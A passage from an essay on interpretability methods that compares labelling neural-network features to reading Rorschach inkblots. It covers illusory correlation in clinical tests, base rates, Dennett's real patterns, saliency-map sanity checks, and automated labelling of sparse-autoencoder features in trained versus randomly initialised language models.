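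The scores for perception and thinking probably did best because they require little interpretation of symbols. Lilienfeld and colleagues observe that someone with disordered thinking may talk incoherently about an inkblot for the same reason they do in an interview. The test then provides a sample of the problem, and the examiner doesn't have to decide what a bat symbolizes. The dependency scale is an exception, since it counts images of things like food and being cared for, and it does relate to dependent behaviour. So the content of an answer can be informative, but researchers have to establish this separately for each kind of content.

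### How experts find signs that don't work

Two studies by the psychologists Loren and Jean Chapman, described in *Illusory Correlation* (Watts, Smith and Lilienfeld, 2015), gave an influential explanation of why experienced clinicians believed in so many scores that lacked support. The explanation was illusory correlation, in which people report a correlation that is absent, weaker than they think, or in the opposite direction.

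The 1967 study was about the Draw-a-Person test, in which a psychologist infers a patient's traits from the patient's drawings of people. The Chapmans asked clinicians which features of a drawing went with which symptoms, and the clinicians largely agreed. For example, 91% said that atypical eyes indicated suspiciousness, and 82% said that a large or emphasised head indicated intelligence. Many earlier studies had failed to find these relations.

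The Chapmans then showed drawings to students who had no clinical experience. Each drawing came with two statements about the man who drew it, such as that he was suspicious of other people or that he worried about how manly he was. The statements covered six symptoms that the clinicians had mentioned. The Chapmans had assigned the statements to the drawings at random, so there was no real link between the drawings' features and the symptoms. The students nevertheless reported the same signs as the clinicians, including that atypical eyes went with suspiciousness and broad shoulders with worry about manliness.

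In 1969, the Chapmans repeated this with the Rorschach and signs of homosexuality, which the American Psychiatric Association listed as a mental disorder until 1973. They surveyed 32 experienced users of the test. Most associated homosexuality with answers that mentioned buttocks or the anus, women's clothing, sex organs, or figures whose sex was unclear or mixed. These signs were mostly stereotypes about gay men, and heterosexual men gave such answers just as often. Earlier research supported two less obvious signs, a monster on the fourth card and a part-human, part-animal figure on the fifth, but almost none of the clinicians mentioned them.

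The Chapmans again gave students made-up cases in which the answers had no relation to the men's sexuality, and the students again reported the signs popular with clinicians. In one variation, these signs never occurred with homosexuality, yet students still reported a strong positive relation. In a second, the two less obvious signs always occurred with homosexuality, but students missed this and picked the popular signs instead.

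These experiments show that people can arrive at the signs without years of practice, and that seeing cases which contradict the signs may not be enough to make people abandon them. Clinicians have a harder task than the students did, since their patients come months apart and some of the diagnoses are wrong. The experiments do not prove that clinicians acquired their beliefs in the same way as the students, because clinicians could also have learned the signs from colleagues or from test manuals, which listed similar ones.

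A name can have the same effect as a picture. The publishers of the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a questionnaire, replaced scale names like "Depression" with numbers, but Dowling and Graham suspected that clinicians still thought in terms of the names. In 1976, they gave students the names of ten scales, without descriptions, and paired them with statements about behaviour so that no statement appeared with one scale more often than with another. Undergraduates reported a relation for six of the ten statements. Graduate students who had taken a course on the questionnaire reported one for nine, so training had, if anything, made the illusion worse. *Illusory Correlations in Graphological Inference* (King and Koehler, 2000) used randomly paired handwriting samples and personality profiles, and Watts and colleagues count its findings among the replications.

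Part of the explanation is that people pay too much attention to cases where the sign and the symptom occur together. Imagine a clinician with 200 patients, half of them suspicious. There are four kinds of patient:

| | Suspicious | Not suspicious |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drew atypical eyes | A = 20 | B = 20 |
| Drew ordinary eyes | C = 80 | D = 80 |

The clinician can remember twenty suspicious patients who drew strange eyes, which feels like a lot of evidence. But half of the people who drew ordinary eyes were suspicious as well. The usual measure of correlation for such a table is

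φ = (AD − BC) / √[(A + B)(C + D)(A + C)(B + D)],

and here AD and BC are both 1,600, so the correlation is exactly zero. Nobody can work this out from the twenty memorable cases alone, however carefully they examine them.

### Two levels of projection

Projection can enter a Rorschach session twice, first when the respondent interprets the blot and again when the expert interprets the response. Even coding a response leaves room for the expert's projection. Male psychologists considered "bra" a sexual answer, while female psychologists considered it clothing. Exner's system resolved the disagreement by coding it as clothing unless the respondent makes a clear sexual reference. Such a rule can make coders consistent, but the expert still has to decide what a clothing answer indicates about the respondent.

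Much like the expert, a person who labels a feature in a neural network looks at how a system responded to various images and infers something about its inner workings. In that respect, the Chapmans' students are a closer parallel than people who see faces in noise. The students had accurate information about which answers went with which men and still misread the pattern.

*Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg, 2026) compared what groups of people see in ambiguous images with what others expect them to see. The images were four Rorschach blots and eight pieces of abstract art. Three hundred people looked at four images each and named three objects, three concepts and a feeling that came to mind. In five further surveys of 300 people each, participants predicted the answers of two contrasting groups, such as Republicans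 and Democrats or morning people and night people. Two language models that accept images, GPT-4o mini and Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, did both tasks. For the first task, the researchers told each model that it belonged to one of the groups.

To measure how different the groups' answers were, the researchers gave each set of words to a language model and asked which of the two groups it came from. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, the percentages of correct answers were:

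| Source of the words | Politics | Gender | Extrovert or introvert | City or country | Morning or night |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People, own answers | 49.3 | 53.8 | 60.0 | 50.8 | 51.9 |
| People, predictions | 65.0 | 74.8 | 77.1 | 74.9 | 78.2 |
| GPT-4o mini, in a role | 50.5 | 50.9 | 77.3 | 55.6 | 64.7 |
| GPT-4o mini, predictions | 90.4 | 84.9 | 99.9 | 95.4 | 97.0 |
| Llama, in a role | 64.0 | 59.9 | 80.9 | 72.9 | 65.0 |
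| Llama, predictions | 79.3 | 90.4 | 97.2 | 95.0 | 85.7 |

It was hard to tell from people's own answers which group they belonged to, but their predictions made the groups look clearly different. Zhao and colleagues call this stereotype exaggeration, because participants moderately exaggerated weak but real tendencies. The models' predictions were more extreme and had little to do with the direct answers of either people or the models themselves, which the researchers call stereotype hallucination.

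The researchers had falsely told the people making predictions that studies had found significant differences between the groups, which may explain some of the exaggeration. Using a language model as the judge may also have skewed the results. It can easily recognise answers that fit a stereotype, but it might miss a real difference that doesn't fit one. This could make the models' predictions look more distinct than they are and people's own answers look more alike. The main human finding is probably right, though, because the researchers also found little difference between the human groups when they directly measured how similar the answers were.

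The claims about language models are less secure. Both models are small, and much stronger ones now exist. Zhao and colleagues also write in their abstract that the models kept hallucinating stereotypes after fine-tuning on participants' answers, but the experiment they describe involved no fine-tuning. They put a participant's answers to three images into GPT-4o mini's prompt and asked it to predict the same person's answers to a fourth. The model's answers were less varied than people's, but a test of predicting individuals cannot show whether the model stereotypes groups.

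### Checking a reading

One way to keep expectations from influencing a reading is to hide the information that triggers them. The psychologist Evelyn Hooker did this twelve years before the Chapmans' Rorschach study. In *The adjustment of the male overt homosexual* (1957), she matched thirty gay men with thirty heterosexual men of similar age, education and IQ, and had clinicians judge their test results without knowing who was who. According to *Beyond the Depathologization of Homosexuality* (Molldrem, 2021), the study found no statistically significant difference in adjustment between the two groups. The clinicians could still have misread individual answers, but their beliefs about gay men could not make them judge one group more harshly, because they did not know which men were gay.

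Blind judging removes one source of error, but to show that a reading is right, researchers also need a criterion outside the test, chosen before they see the results. Lilienfeld and colleagues describe how interpreters of the Thematic Apperception Test could take a man's aggressive stories as a sign of aggression if he behaved aggressively, and as a sign of aggression he was afraid to express if he was meek. His behaviour therefore could not count against the reading. The criterion also has to be independent of the test. If a psychiatrist makes a diagnosis after looking at the Rorschach results, a correlation between the two is little evidence that the reading is right.

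Even a score that passes such a test may be useless in practice if the condition has a low base rate, meaning that few people have it. Researchers often compare equal numbers of people with and without a disorder, but most disorders are much rarer than that. For example, about one in six Californians in a nonpatient sample scored in the pathological range on the Schizophrenia Index. If the index also identifies 80% of people who have schizophrenia, then in a study with 500 people of each kind, it would flag 400 people correctly and about 83 wrongly, so a positive result would be right 83% of the time. In a population of 1,000 where 1% have schizophrenia, it would flag 8 people correctly and 165 wrongly, so a positive result would be right less than 5% of the time.

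The same arithmetic applies to labels for features in a neural network. Chiaburu and colleagues tested their labels on equal numbers of strongly activating and random images, but many features are active on only a small fraction of all images. If a feature is active on 1% of images, and its label fits 80% of those and a sixth of the rest, the label will do well on a balanced test. But more than 95% of the images it fits will not activate the feature.

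## What follows from pareidolia about explanations, and what does not

The experiments with noise refute the general claim that whenever a symbol means something to a reader, the reader has understood what produced it. The people who saw an S in white noise found a definite meaning in it, but nothing in the process that generated the noise corresponded to the S.

But these experiments can't show how often labels for AI models are wrong. People see faces in clouds, yet nearly all the faces anyone sees in a day belong to people. What a reader needs to know is how much more likely a label is to fit if it seems meaningful. By Bayes' rule,

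odds that a meaningful label fits = prior odds × P(meaningful | fits) / P(meaningful | does not fit).

If readers never found wrong labels meaningful, every label they found meaningful would fit. Pareidolia shows that they sometimes do, but how often depends on the readers, the labels and the model. Suppose half of all labels fit, and readers find 90% of those meaningful. A label they find meaningful then fits 90% of the time if they also find 10% of the wrong labels meaningful, but only 60% of the time if they find 60% of the wrong ones meaningful.

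The ratio is probably close to 1 for labels that a language model writes, because the model produces a readable phrase whether or not the phrase fits. Readability is then almost no evidence that a label is right, even if most of the labels are.

### What makes a mark represent something

In 1981, the philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like a drawing of Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill and isn't trying to draw anyone, so Putnam denied that the trail depicts him. Resemblance isn't necessary either, since the words "Winston Churchill" refer to the man without looking like him. An intention to draw Churchill doesn't fully explain how a drawing depicts him, because a person must already be able to think about Churchill to have that intention, and something has to make that thought about him. Putnam argued that words and thoughts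 need the right kind of causal connection to the things they are about.

Philosophers dispute this answer. *Brains in a Vat*, a later critique, reads the ant as part of an argument for a causal theory of reference. It contends that Putnam's account and some of his other assumptions together imply that we cannot know what we mean or think. It also contends that fixing this problem would undermine his argument. But someone can reject the causal theory and still agree that the ant didn't draw Churchill.

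In a machine explanation, the feature corresponds to the trail. The images that activate it most look like a collection of pale tails, which may or may not be what the feature represents. The label differs from the trail because English speakers use the word "tail" to refer to tails, so a wrong label is false rather than meaningless.

Unlike the ant, the network is causally connected to the right sort of thing, because its developers trained it on photographs. But this doesn't settle which label is correct, because training also connected the network to the pose of the tail and to flight.

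Programmers can also mislead themselves with the names they choose. In the *SIGART Newsletter* in April 1976, the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticized "wishful mnemonics", such as calling parts of a program UNDERSTAND or GOAL. In a passage reproduced in the web article *wishful mnemonics* (2023), he writes that a researcher who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND is "(until proven innocent) merely begging the question". He advised calling it G0034 instead and seeing if anyone still believes that it implements some part of understanding.

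Renaming a program doesn't change how it runs, so if the argument for it seems weaker under the new name, the argument was persuasive partly because of the old one. Labels for features tend to be better supported than program names, because people usually look at what activates a feature before they name it. But McDermott's advice still applies to these labels, and researchers can follow it by replacing the concept words in an explanation.

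### Feeling that one understands

Philosophers of science have mostly rejected defining understanding as a feeling, a definition that would rescue the claim that meaningful explanations give understanding. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, reports broad agreement that understanding is more than an "aha!" feeling. The philosopher J. D. Trout argued in 2002 that the sense of understanding comes partly from overconfidence and hindsight, which makes it a poor guide to whether an explanation is good.

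In *Axe the X in XAI*, a paper on explainable AI, Páez argues that people should judge understanding by what someone can do with it. In an example Páez borrows from the philosopher Henk de Regt, a student who has learned to answer "because of the increase of CO2" knows what causes global warming but doesn't yet understand why it happens. The student also has to grasp how the cause produces the effect, which requires a model of the climate that includes the greenhouse effect. Páez also draws on the philosophers Jaakko Kuorikoski and Petri Ylikoski, who hold that understanding something means being able to say correctly what would happen if things were different.

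This approach has the practical advantage that people can fail the test, which they cannot do with Holzinger and colleagues' questionnaire.

A historical example from de Regt suggests another reason not to rely on the feeling of understanding. In the seventeenth century, people generally thought that a theory of mechanics was intelligible only if objects acted on each other by contact. After Newton's theory of gravitation succeeded, action at a distance became the model of intelligibility. De Regt concludes that standards of intelligibility depend on their historical context. If people can come to find a theory intelligible because it has succeeded, how intelligible it seems is not independent evidence that it is right.

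Success in use also comes in degrees. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Sokol and Flach, 2021) describes a distinction between functional and structural understanding. Someone with a functional understanding of a light knows that flipping the switch turns it on, while someone with a structural understanding also knows that the switch closes a circuit and that the current heats the filament. Both can predict what the switch will do, but probably only the second can predict what will happen if another bulb is added to the circuit. A person who knows that turning up a feature whitens a bird's tail has a functional understanding of the feature. That may be all they need, but it doesn't imply that they could predict the effect of retraining the network.

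### When a description picks out the right cases

A description of a trained network is hard to check because nobody knows the true rule. Müller and Holzinger (2019) avoided this problem in *Kandinsky Patterns* by making artificial pictures from rules they had written themselves. In their main examples, each picture, called a Kandinsky figure, contains four objects, each a circle, square or triangle in red, blue or yellow. A Kandinsky pattern is the set of all figures for which a given statement is true. Two statements are equivalent if and only if they pick out the same set of figures.

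Under one of their rules, the figure has two separate pairs of objects with the same shape, and the colours match in one pair but differ in the other. Two red circles with a blue triangle and a yellow triangle would fit.

Suppose someone has seen several such figures and says, "There are two pairs of objects with the same shape." This is true of every figure in the pattern, but it is too broad. It also allows two red circles with two blue triangles, which is a counterexample because the colours match in both pairs.

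Someone else might say, "There are two triangles of different colours and two circles of the same colour." Every figure that fits this description is in the pattern, but the description is too narrow. A figure with two red squares, a blue circle and a yellow circle refutes it, because that figure is also in the pattern.

If K_h is the set of figures that fit a hypothesis and K_gt is the set that fit the true rule, the figures that refute the hypothesis are

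(K_h \ K_gt) ∪ (K_gt \ K_h),

where A \ B means everything in A that is not in B. The hypothesis is right only if this set is empty.

We can count how far off the two hypotheses are. The table does not account for size or position, and leaves out figures in which all four objects have the same shape.

| Statement | Kinds of figure that fit | Of these, kinds in the pattern | Kinds in the pattern it misses |
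| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True rule | 54 | 54 | 0 |
| Two pairs with the same shape | 108 | 54 | 0 |
| Triangles differ in colour, circles match | 9 | 9 | 45 |

People who see only figures from the pattern will never find out that the broad hypothesis is wrong, because all of those figures fit it. They will usually find out quickly that the narrow one is wrong, because only a sixth of the kinds of figure in the pattern fit it. If all kinds are equally common, five random figures will all fit the narrow hypothesis about once in 7,800 tries.

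This is a problem for anyone who names a feature from its most active images, since those images cannot show that a name is too broad. Showing that requires images that fit the name but don't activate the feature. This may partly explain why GPT-5.6-Terra predicted Gu and colleagues' features better when it also saw the least active images. A name that is too narrow can also go unnoticed, because the most active images are not a random sample of everything that activates a feature.

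Even a description that picks out exactly the right figures can be wrong about how a network recognises them. For the figures counted in the table, the true rule is equivalent to "two shapes, two objects of each, and exactly three different combinations of shape and colour". A network could count combinations without comparing the colours within a pair. The two rules are the same under Müller and Holzinger's definition, and they give the same answer for every figure of this kind. A researcher would have to study the inside of the network to find out which one describes its computation.

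### When a name carries over to a machine

Kandinsky figures are also unusually easy to describe because the properties that define them already have names. A network may divide up the world in ways that don't match people's concepts. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) proposed conditions under which a person can give part of a machine the name of a human concept. One of its examples is a heatmap of a red sports car. It shows which pixels mattered, but not whether the prediction depended on the object being a car, being red or being sporty.

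They imagine a person with a set of knobs, each of which controls one factor in the picture, such as an object's colour or shape. The person also has a display of the machine's internal variables. If turning the colour knob moves one of the variables, and no other knob moves it, the person can reasonably call that variable "colour". In the simplest case, where the knobs don't affect each other, each named variable M_j must have the form

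M_j = μ_j(G_π(j), N_j).

Here G_π(j) is the one factor that the variable tracks, N_j is random noise, and μ_j is the function that turns the factor into the variable's value. There are two conditions:

- As long as the factor stays the same, changing the other factors does not change the variable.
- As the factor increases, the variable's average value either always rises or always falls.

A variable called "paleness of the tail" would break the first condition if it changed when the bird moved its tail. It would break the second if it were high for grey tails and low for both black and white ones. It would then depend only on paleness, but someone who read a low value couldn't tell a black tail from a white one. Researchers often treat the first condition, called disentanglement, as a mark of interpretability. Marconato and colleagues point out that it isn't enough, because a variable could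 meet it and still scramble the values of its factor arbitrarily.

A variable can also match its name and still contain information that the name doesn't cover. Researchers call this concept leakage. Marconato and colleagues describe an experiment with pictures of a white shape on a black background. During training, the shape was always in the centre, and a model learned variables for its shape and size from labelled examples. In the test pictures, the shape was nearer the top-right or bottom-left corner. A second model predicted which corner was closer, using only the variables for shape and size. It did better than chance, so these variables must have contained information about position.

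They measure leakage by how much better the best possible predictor does with the named variables than without them:

Λ = max E[log q(Y | M)] − max E[log r(Y)],

where Y is the answer, M is the set of named variables, and q and r are the probabilities that the two predictors give to the right answer. They prove that if the variables contain no information about the irrelevant factors, leakage is zero. They also state the converse, that zero leakage means no such information, but this doesn't follow. A variable could record how far the shape is to one side of the diagonal between the two corners. This is information about position, but it doesn't help to say which corner is closer.

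Marconato and colleagues extend their account to concepts that depend on each other, as people's concepts often do. Heating a piece of metal can change its colour, and a person who knows this would not call a variable "temperature" unless changing the temperature also had the right effect on the colour variable. The machine may also represent a group of related factors in its own way, such as polar coordinates for position, provided that a person can follow the conversion. Whether they can depends on the person. The word "intraepithelial" may be essential in an explanation for a doctor but mean nothing to a patient.

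This account is stricter than asking whether a label seems right, and it gives a good idea of what checking a label would involve. It is hard to apply to ordinary photographs, because nobody has a way to change only the colour of a bird's tail. It also tests only how the machine's variables respond to the world. Marconato and colleagues distinguish this from faithfulness, which is whether an explanation agrees with the computation that produced the behaviour.

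### Whether a network is like an inkblot

The strongest reason to doubt the comparison with inkblots is that networks are trained. A network that classifies birds well must have learned some real regularities in photographs of birds, so a pattern people see in its activity may really be there, unlike the bats they see in Rorschach's blots.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave a useful account of what this could mean in "Real Patterns" (1991). A pattern is real, on this account, if it allows a shorter description of the data than listing every item. One of Dennett's examples was a striped image with varying amounts of noise. Suppose the image has 900 dots, each black or white. Listing them takes 900 bits. Alternatively, one can describe the stripes in a few bits and then list the exceptions. If noise has flipped a proportion p of the dots, the exceptions take about

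900 × [−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)] bits.

Specifying which dots are flipped takes about 73 bits when 1% are flipped and about 422 bits when 10% are, so the stripes are a real pattern in both images. When 50% are flipped, it takes 900 bits, as many as recording every dot directly, so describing the stripes doesn't shorten the description. Similarly, when someone sees a face in pure noise, describing the image as a face with exceptions would not usually take fewer bits.

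Labels can pass this test, which is a good reason to think they are more than projection. If a feature is active in half of 1,000 photographs, recording which ones takes 1,000 bits. A label that correctly predicts 90% of them reduces this to about 469 bits, plus the bits needed to state the label.

It doesn't show that the label describes what the network computes, though. Another label that is right about 80% of the photographs would also reduce the list to about 722 bits, so it would also describe a real pattern. Dennett accepted that two people could find different real patterns in the same data. "Pale tail" and "in flight" could both be real patterns in a feature's activity even if the feature responds only to colour. A labelling method might also find patterns that have nothing to do with training, which is why researchers try such methods on randomised networks.

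Charles (2018), in *Interpreting Deep Learning*, compared theories of neural networks to a Rorschach test. Charles listed more than twenty kinds of theory and noticed that they tended to match the theorists' backgrounds. Physicists found connections to physics, and researchers known for work on sparsity (describing signals with few components) found sparsity.

One example shows how such a reading can arise. Each layer of a standard network multiplies the previous layer's values x by some weights W, adds an offset b, and applies a simple function f:

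x_next = f(Wx + b).

A well-known method for finding a sparse description β of a signal y repeats the step

β_next = P((I − AᵀA)β + Aᵀy),

where A is a matrix of possible components, I is the identity matrix, and P is another simple function. If W = I − AᵀA and b = Aᵀy, the two formulas have the same form, and the network appears to be searching for a sparse description. This is a genuine mathematical result about networks with such weights. Whether any particular trained network has weights like these is a separate question.

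Charles also gives a reason not to treat the variety of theories as proof of projection. The Kalman filter, a standard algorithm for tracking something over time, has at least three different derivations, all correct. It has only a few operations, so people can check each derivation against it. Charles thought that theorists of deep learning needed to separate results that hold from any perspective from those that depend on a particular network's configuration.

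Offert (2017), in *"I know it when I see it"*, raised a related worry about pictures of networks. To show what a neuron responds to, researchers often search for the image that activates it most. A plain search tends to produce meaningless, noisy patterns, so they add a preference for natural-looking images. In its simplest form, the search maximises

a(x) − λR(x),

where a(x) is the neuron's activity on image x, R(x) is how unnatural the image looks, and λ is how much the researchers care about this. When λ is zero, the result may look like noise. As λ increases, the result looks more natural, but this comes from the researchers' preference and says nothing about the neuron. Someone who sees only the finished picture can't tell how much of it is due to each.

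One of Offert's examples, in which Gabriel Goh generated images from a Yahoo network that detects pornography, is harder to interpret. The images meant to score lowest for pornography looked like hills and streams. Goh concluded that Yahoo had probably used such scenes as negative examples in training. Offert takes this as a case of human bias, in which the developers had turned "not pornography" into a specific idea of pleasant scenery. This criticism is fair, but it also suggests that the pictures revealed something true about the network. Yahoo had not released the training data, so Goh's explanation remained a guess.

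Offert recommends using many images instead of one to represent part of a network. This helped with the GoogLeNet neuron that had seemed to respond to dogs' heads.

### Whether a simplified explanation can be good enough

Some critics object to any explanation that works differently from the model it explains. A common target is LIME, a method that explains one decision at a time. To explain why a network labelled a photograph "cat", LIME makes many copies with different parts greyed out and runs the network on each one. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the network's outputs, giving more importance to the copies closest to the original. The parts of the photograph with the largest weights become the explanation.

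The network doesn't compute a weighted sum of this kind, and the two will sometimes disagree. Babic and colleagues, whom Fleisher quotes, call what people get from such methods "ersatz understanding". Fleisher replies that scientists learn from false models all the time. The ideal gas law,

PV = nRT,

relates the pressure P, volume V and temperature T of an amount of gas n, with a constant R. It treats molecules as if they took up almost no space and did not attract each other. No such molecules exist, but students who learn the law do come to understand something about gases.

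The analogy is convincing, but it depends on knowing where the ideal gas law works. For one mole of carbon dioxide at 27°C in 25 litres, the law gives a pressure within half a percent of the more accurate van der Waals equation. In a quarter of a litre, the pressure it gives is about 60% too high. An engineer who knows this can use the law safely.

Fleisher gives three signs that a falsehood is a useful idealisation: it makes the model simple enough to follow, shows which factors don't matter, and draws attention to a particular causal pattern. These signs are not conclusive. Fleisher concedes that an obviously false model can be simple too, and expects a good idealisation to also fit the data and make useful predictions.

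LIME can meet this standard. In one case, it showed that a network distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Someone who knows this can predict that the network will tend to mistake huskies in snow for wolves. The explanation leaves out nearly everything about how the network works, but it still gives some understanding of what the network will do.

Páez is more critical of LIME. He accepts simplified models of a whole network, such as short decision trees, if they are "true enough" for the user's purpose. But he argues that methods like LIME show which parts of an input mattered without showing why, so people cannot use them to predict what the network will do with other inputs. The snow example suggests that this claim is too broad, though a person needed several photographs and some knowledge of wolves to infer a general rule from the highlighted pixels.

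A label can be an idealisation in the same way. If a feature responds strongly to pale tails and occasionally to pale wings, "pale tail feathers" is a reasonable simplification. But labelling a neuron that responds to fur "dog's head" is misleading, because people would wrongly expect it, for example, not to respond to a furry-looking spoon. Both labels can seem equally meaningful, so people can only tell them apart by testing the predictions that follow from each.

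### Meaningful readings as hypotheses

Another defence of suggestive labels is that researchers have to start somewhere. Müller and Holzinger describe explanation as a process of forming a hypothesis and refining it, and a label that comes to mind at once is an easy hypothesis to form. The origin of a hypothesis doesn't determine whether it is true, so someone who predicts rain because a cloud looks like an umbrella may still be right.

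This defence holds only if people test the label on images they didn't use to come up with it, and are willing to give it up. The Chapmans' students were bad at this, and kept reporting signs that their cases contradicted.

Relying on what comes to mind can also keep people from testing better hypotheses. This probably happened when clinicians overlooked the two less obvious Rorschach signs that research supported.

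## Tests on networks that have learned nothing

A network with random weights is the simplest null model because it has learned nothing. If a method's explanations look as convincing for this network as for a trained one, something other than learning makes them look convincing.

### Heatmaps

This test first became well known through its use on heatmaps. The simplest heatmap uses the gradient. If S(x) is a network's score for "bird" on a photograph x, the map shows ∂S/∂xᵢ for each pixel i, which is how much the score would change if that pixel changed slightly. By 2018, researchers had invented many more elaborate methods, often guided by how good the heatmaps looked.

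Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested several of these methods in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced the weights of a trained image classifier, Inception v3, with random numbers block by block, starting from the output, until nothing it had learned was left. They also trained networks on smaller sets of images with shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of those labels but could only guess on new images. A heatmap that explains what a network has learned about images and their labels should look very different after either change.

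Plain gradients passed, and so did GradCAM, which works from the network's last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values as it works back from the output to the pixels, produced almost the same maps no matter how many of the weights were random. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp transitions in a picture without using a trained network. Adebayo and colleagues warn that people are prone to confirmation bias when judging such maps, because they expect a bird classifier to use the bird's edges.

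Some methods gave mixed results. One multiplies each pixel by its gradient, xᵢ × ∂S/∂xᵢ. Its maps still showed the outline of the bird after several blocks of the network were randomised. But the signs, which indicate whether a pixel counts for or against "bird", were scrambled almost as soon as the top layers were random.

A very simple model shows why the outline survives. If the score is a weighted sum, S = w·x, the gradient is w. With random weights, the gradient map is white noise, and multiplying it by the photograph gives a noisy copy of the photograph. People who see a bird in this copy are right, but the bird comes from the photograph and the network contributes only noise.

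*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the results of these tests depend on the images. It used pictures with more than one object, only one of which determined the right answer. Guided Backpropagation passed, because it highlighted the relevant object for the trained network and gave a visibly different map for a random network. This is a good reason not to reject a method because of one failure. But in a photograph of a single bird, a correct map and an edge detector's map can look much the same, and many of the pictures people want explained are like that.

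### How a feature gets its label and score

The same test applies to labels for the features of a sparse autoencoder. An SAE approximates a network's internal activity x at each moment as a sum of a few directions,

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + b,

where dⱼ is the direction of feature j, zⱼ is how active the feature is, and b is a constant. Most of the z's are zero at any given moment. An SAE can have tens of thousands of features, far too many for people to label by hand, so researchers have language models do it. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used GPT-4o-mini and this procedure:

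1. Run the network on a large amount of text and record where the feature is active.
2. Collect up to 15 passages on which it is most active.
3. Ask the language model for a short description of what they have in common. This is the label.
4. Collect 100 test passages, 50 that activate the feature to varying degrees and 50 random ones that don't.
5. Give a separate copy of the language model the label and the test passages, and ask it which ones activate the feature.

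The auto-interpretability score is the share of these answers that are right. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) writes it as

score = (1/M) Σ 1[ŷₘ = yₘ],

where M is the number of passages, yₘ is 1 if passage m activates the feature and 0 if it doesn't, ŷₘ is the language model's prediction, and 1[…] counts 1 for each match. Guessing would score about 0.5 on this test.

The random passages can show that a label is much too broad. But the formula doesn't measure whether the network learned the feature or uses it, so a high score shows only that the label fits the input.

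### Labels for random language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tried this on Pythia, a family of language models, using sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and starts by turning each token into a vector called its embedding. The researchers trained SAEs on five versions of the models:

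- the ordinary trained model
- a model with random numbers for all its weights, with the same mean and variance as the trained ones
- a model with random weights but the trained embeddings
- the model as it was before any training
- a control that kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred, so that the word "papers" never looked the same twice

They sampled 100 features from each SAE and had Llama 3.1 70B label and score them. Their main scoring method was fuzzing, in which they marked certain tokens in a passage and asked Llama whether those were the ones that activate the feature. They reported the result as an AUROC, the probability that Llama ranks a random correct example above a random incorrect one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

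For the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to 0.5. Random versions of the smallest models scored relatively badly, but the gap narrowed as the models got bigger. For two of the models, the researchers trained the SAEs on ten times as much text and got similar results. They also trained some very small SAEs on the one-billion-parameter model. These were clearly worse at reconstructing the model's activity, but their labels scored about as well as those of the full-sized SAEs.

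The paper's examples help explain these scores. One feature from an untrained model responded to the word "papers", whether it meant abrasive papers, essays or a driver's documents. Its label, that the word often refers to written documents, is mostly right. Another feature responded to "small", and its label referred to adjectives describing size.

Other labels were much worse. One feature in a randomised model was most active on the letters "Stark" in Starkville, a company called Stark Raving Solutions, and Tony Stark. The language model labelled the feature as nouns for people or entities that have authority over something. This is closer to pareidolia, because the language model gave an abstract theme to passages that shared only a string of letters.

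Most people would probably say that a feature for "papers" is less interesting than one for, say, economic development. Heap and colleagues looked for a way to measure this difference and chose the entropy of a feature's activity over tokens. If pₜ is the share of the feature's total activity that falls on token t in its most active passages, then

H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ.

A feature that responds only to the token "papers" has an entropy of 0 bits, while one that responds equally to eight different tokens has 3 bits.

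In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. In the random models, it was generally lower and did not rise in this way. Entropy can therefore distinguish trained models from random ones even when their labels score equally well.

High entropy alone doesn't show that a feature is abstract. The control had consistently high entropy because its features responded to unrelated tokens, and its labels were useless. The trained model stood out because some of its features had both high entropy and high scores, meaning they responded to many different tokens and a short label still predicted which ones. Heap and colleagues present the measure as preliminary, and it would miss an abstract feature that was active mostly on one word.

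### True labels without learning

It may seem strange that a random network has features with accurate labels at all. The main reason is probably that the text already has structure, and random weights don't destroy it. Suppose that x is a vector made from a few active causes z, such as which words are present, so that x = Dz plus a little noise. If a random layer multiplies x by a matrix W, the result is

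Wx = (WD)z + W × noise.

The same few causes remain, but in new directions, and an SAE can find them again. Real networks also contain nonlinear steps, and Heap and colleagues found signs that random networks can make their input look sparser than it was. They leave open which effect matters more. The control fits either explanation, because if "papers" has a different vector each time it appears, the network has no consistent cause to pass on.

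Accurate labels for random networks are therefore unlike faces seen in noise. Anyone can check that the "papers" feature is active on the word "papers" and use the label to predict where it will be active next, so the label describes a real pattern in Dennett's sense.

A feature's label can fit the text without showing that the network has learned a mechanism. Someone who sees the label "papers" on a feature in a trained network may conclude that the network has learned a concept of papers, but the same label could describe a feature in a random network, which has learned nothing. The label would be accurate there too, since the feature does respond to the word, and Heap and colleagues accept that an SAE might be faithfully describing a very simple computation of this kind. But a reader learns little more from such a label than that the word is in the text, which they could see by reading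 it.

Heap and colleagues' result is about what an average score can prove. It does not show that the SAE features of trained networks are just words passed along from the input, and they say explicitly that they do not claim this. A single feature in a trained network may well be abstract, learned and correctly labelled.

### Where training makes a difference

In some experiments, trained networks do much better than random ones. According to Heap and colleagues, Bricken and colleagues found in 2023 that auto-interpretability scores clearly separated trained single-layer transformers from random ones. This agrees with the larger gap that Heap and colleagues found in their smallest models.

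The clearest case comes from board games. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, trained SAEs on two small language models that had learned to continue lists of moves, one for chess and one for Othello. Instead of asking for labels, they wrote down in advance what good features might represent, such as "there is a knight on f3". They then measured two things:

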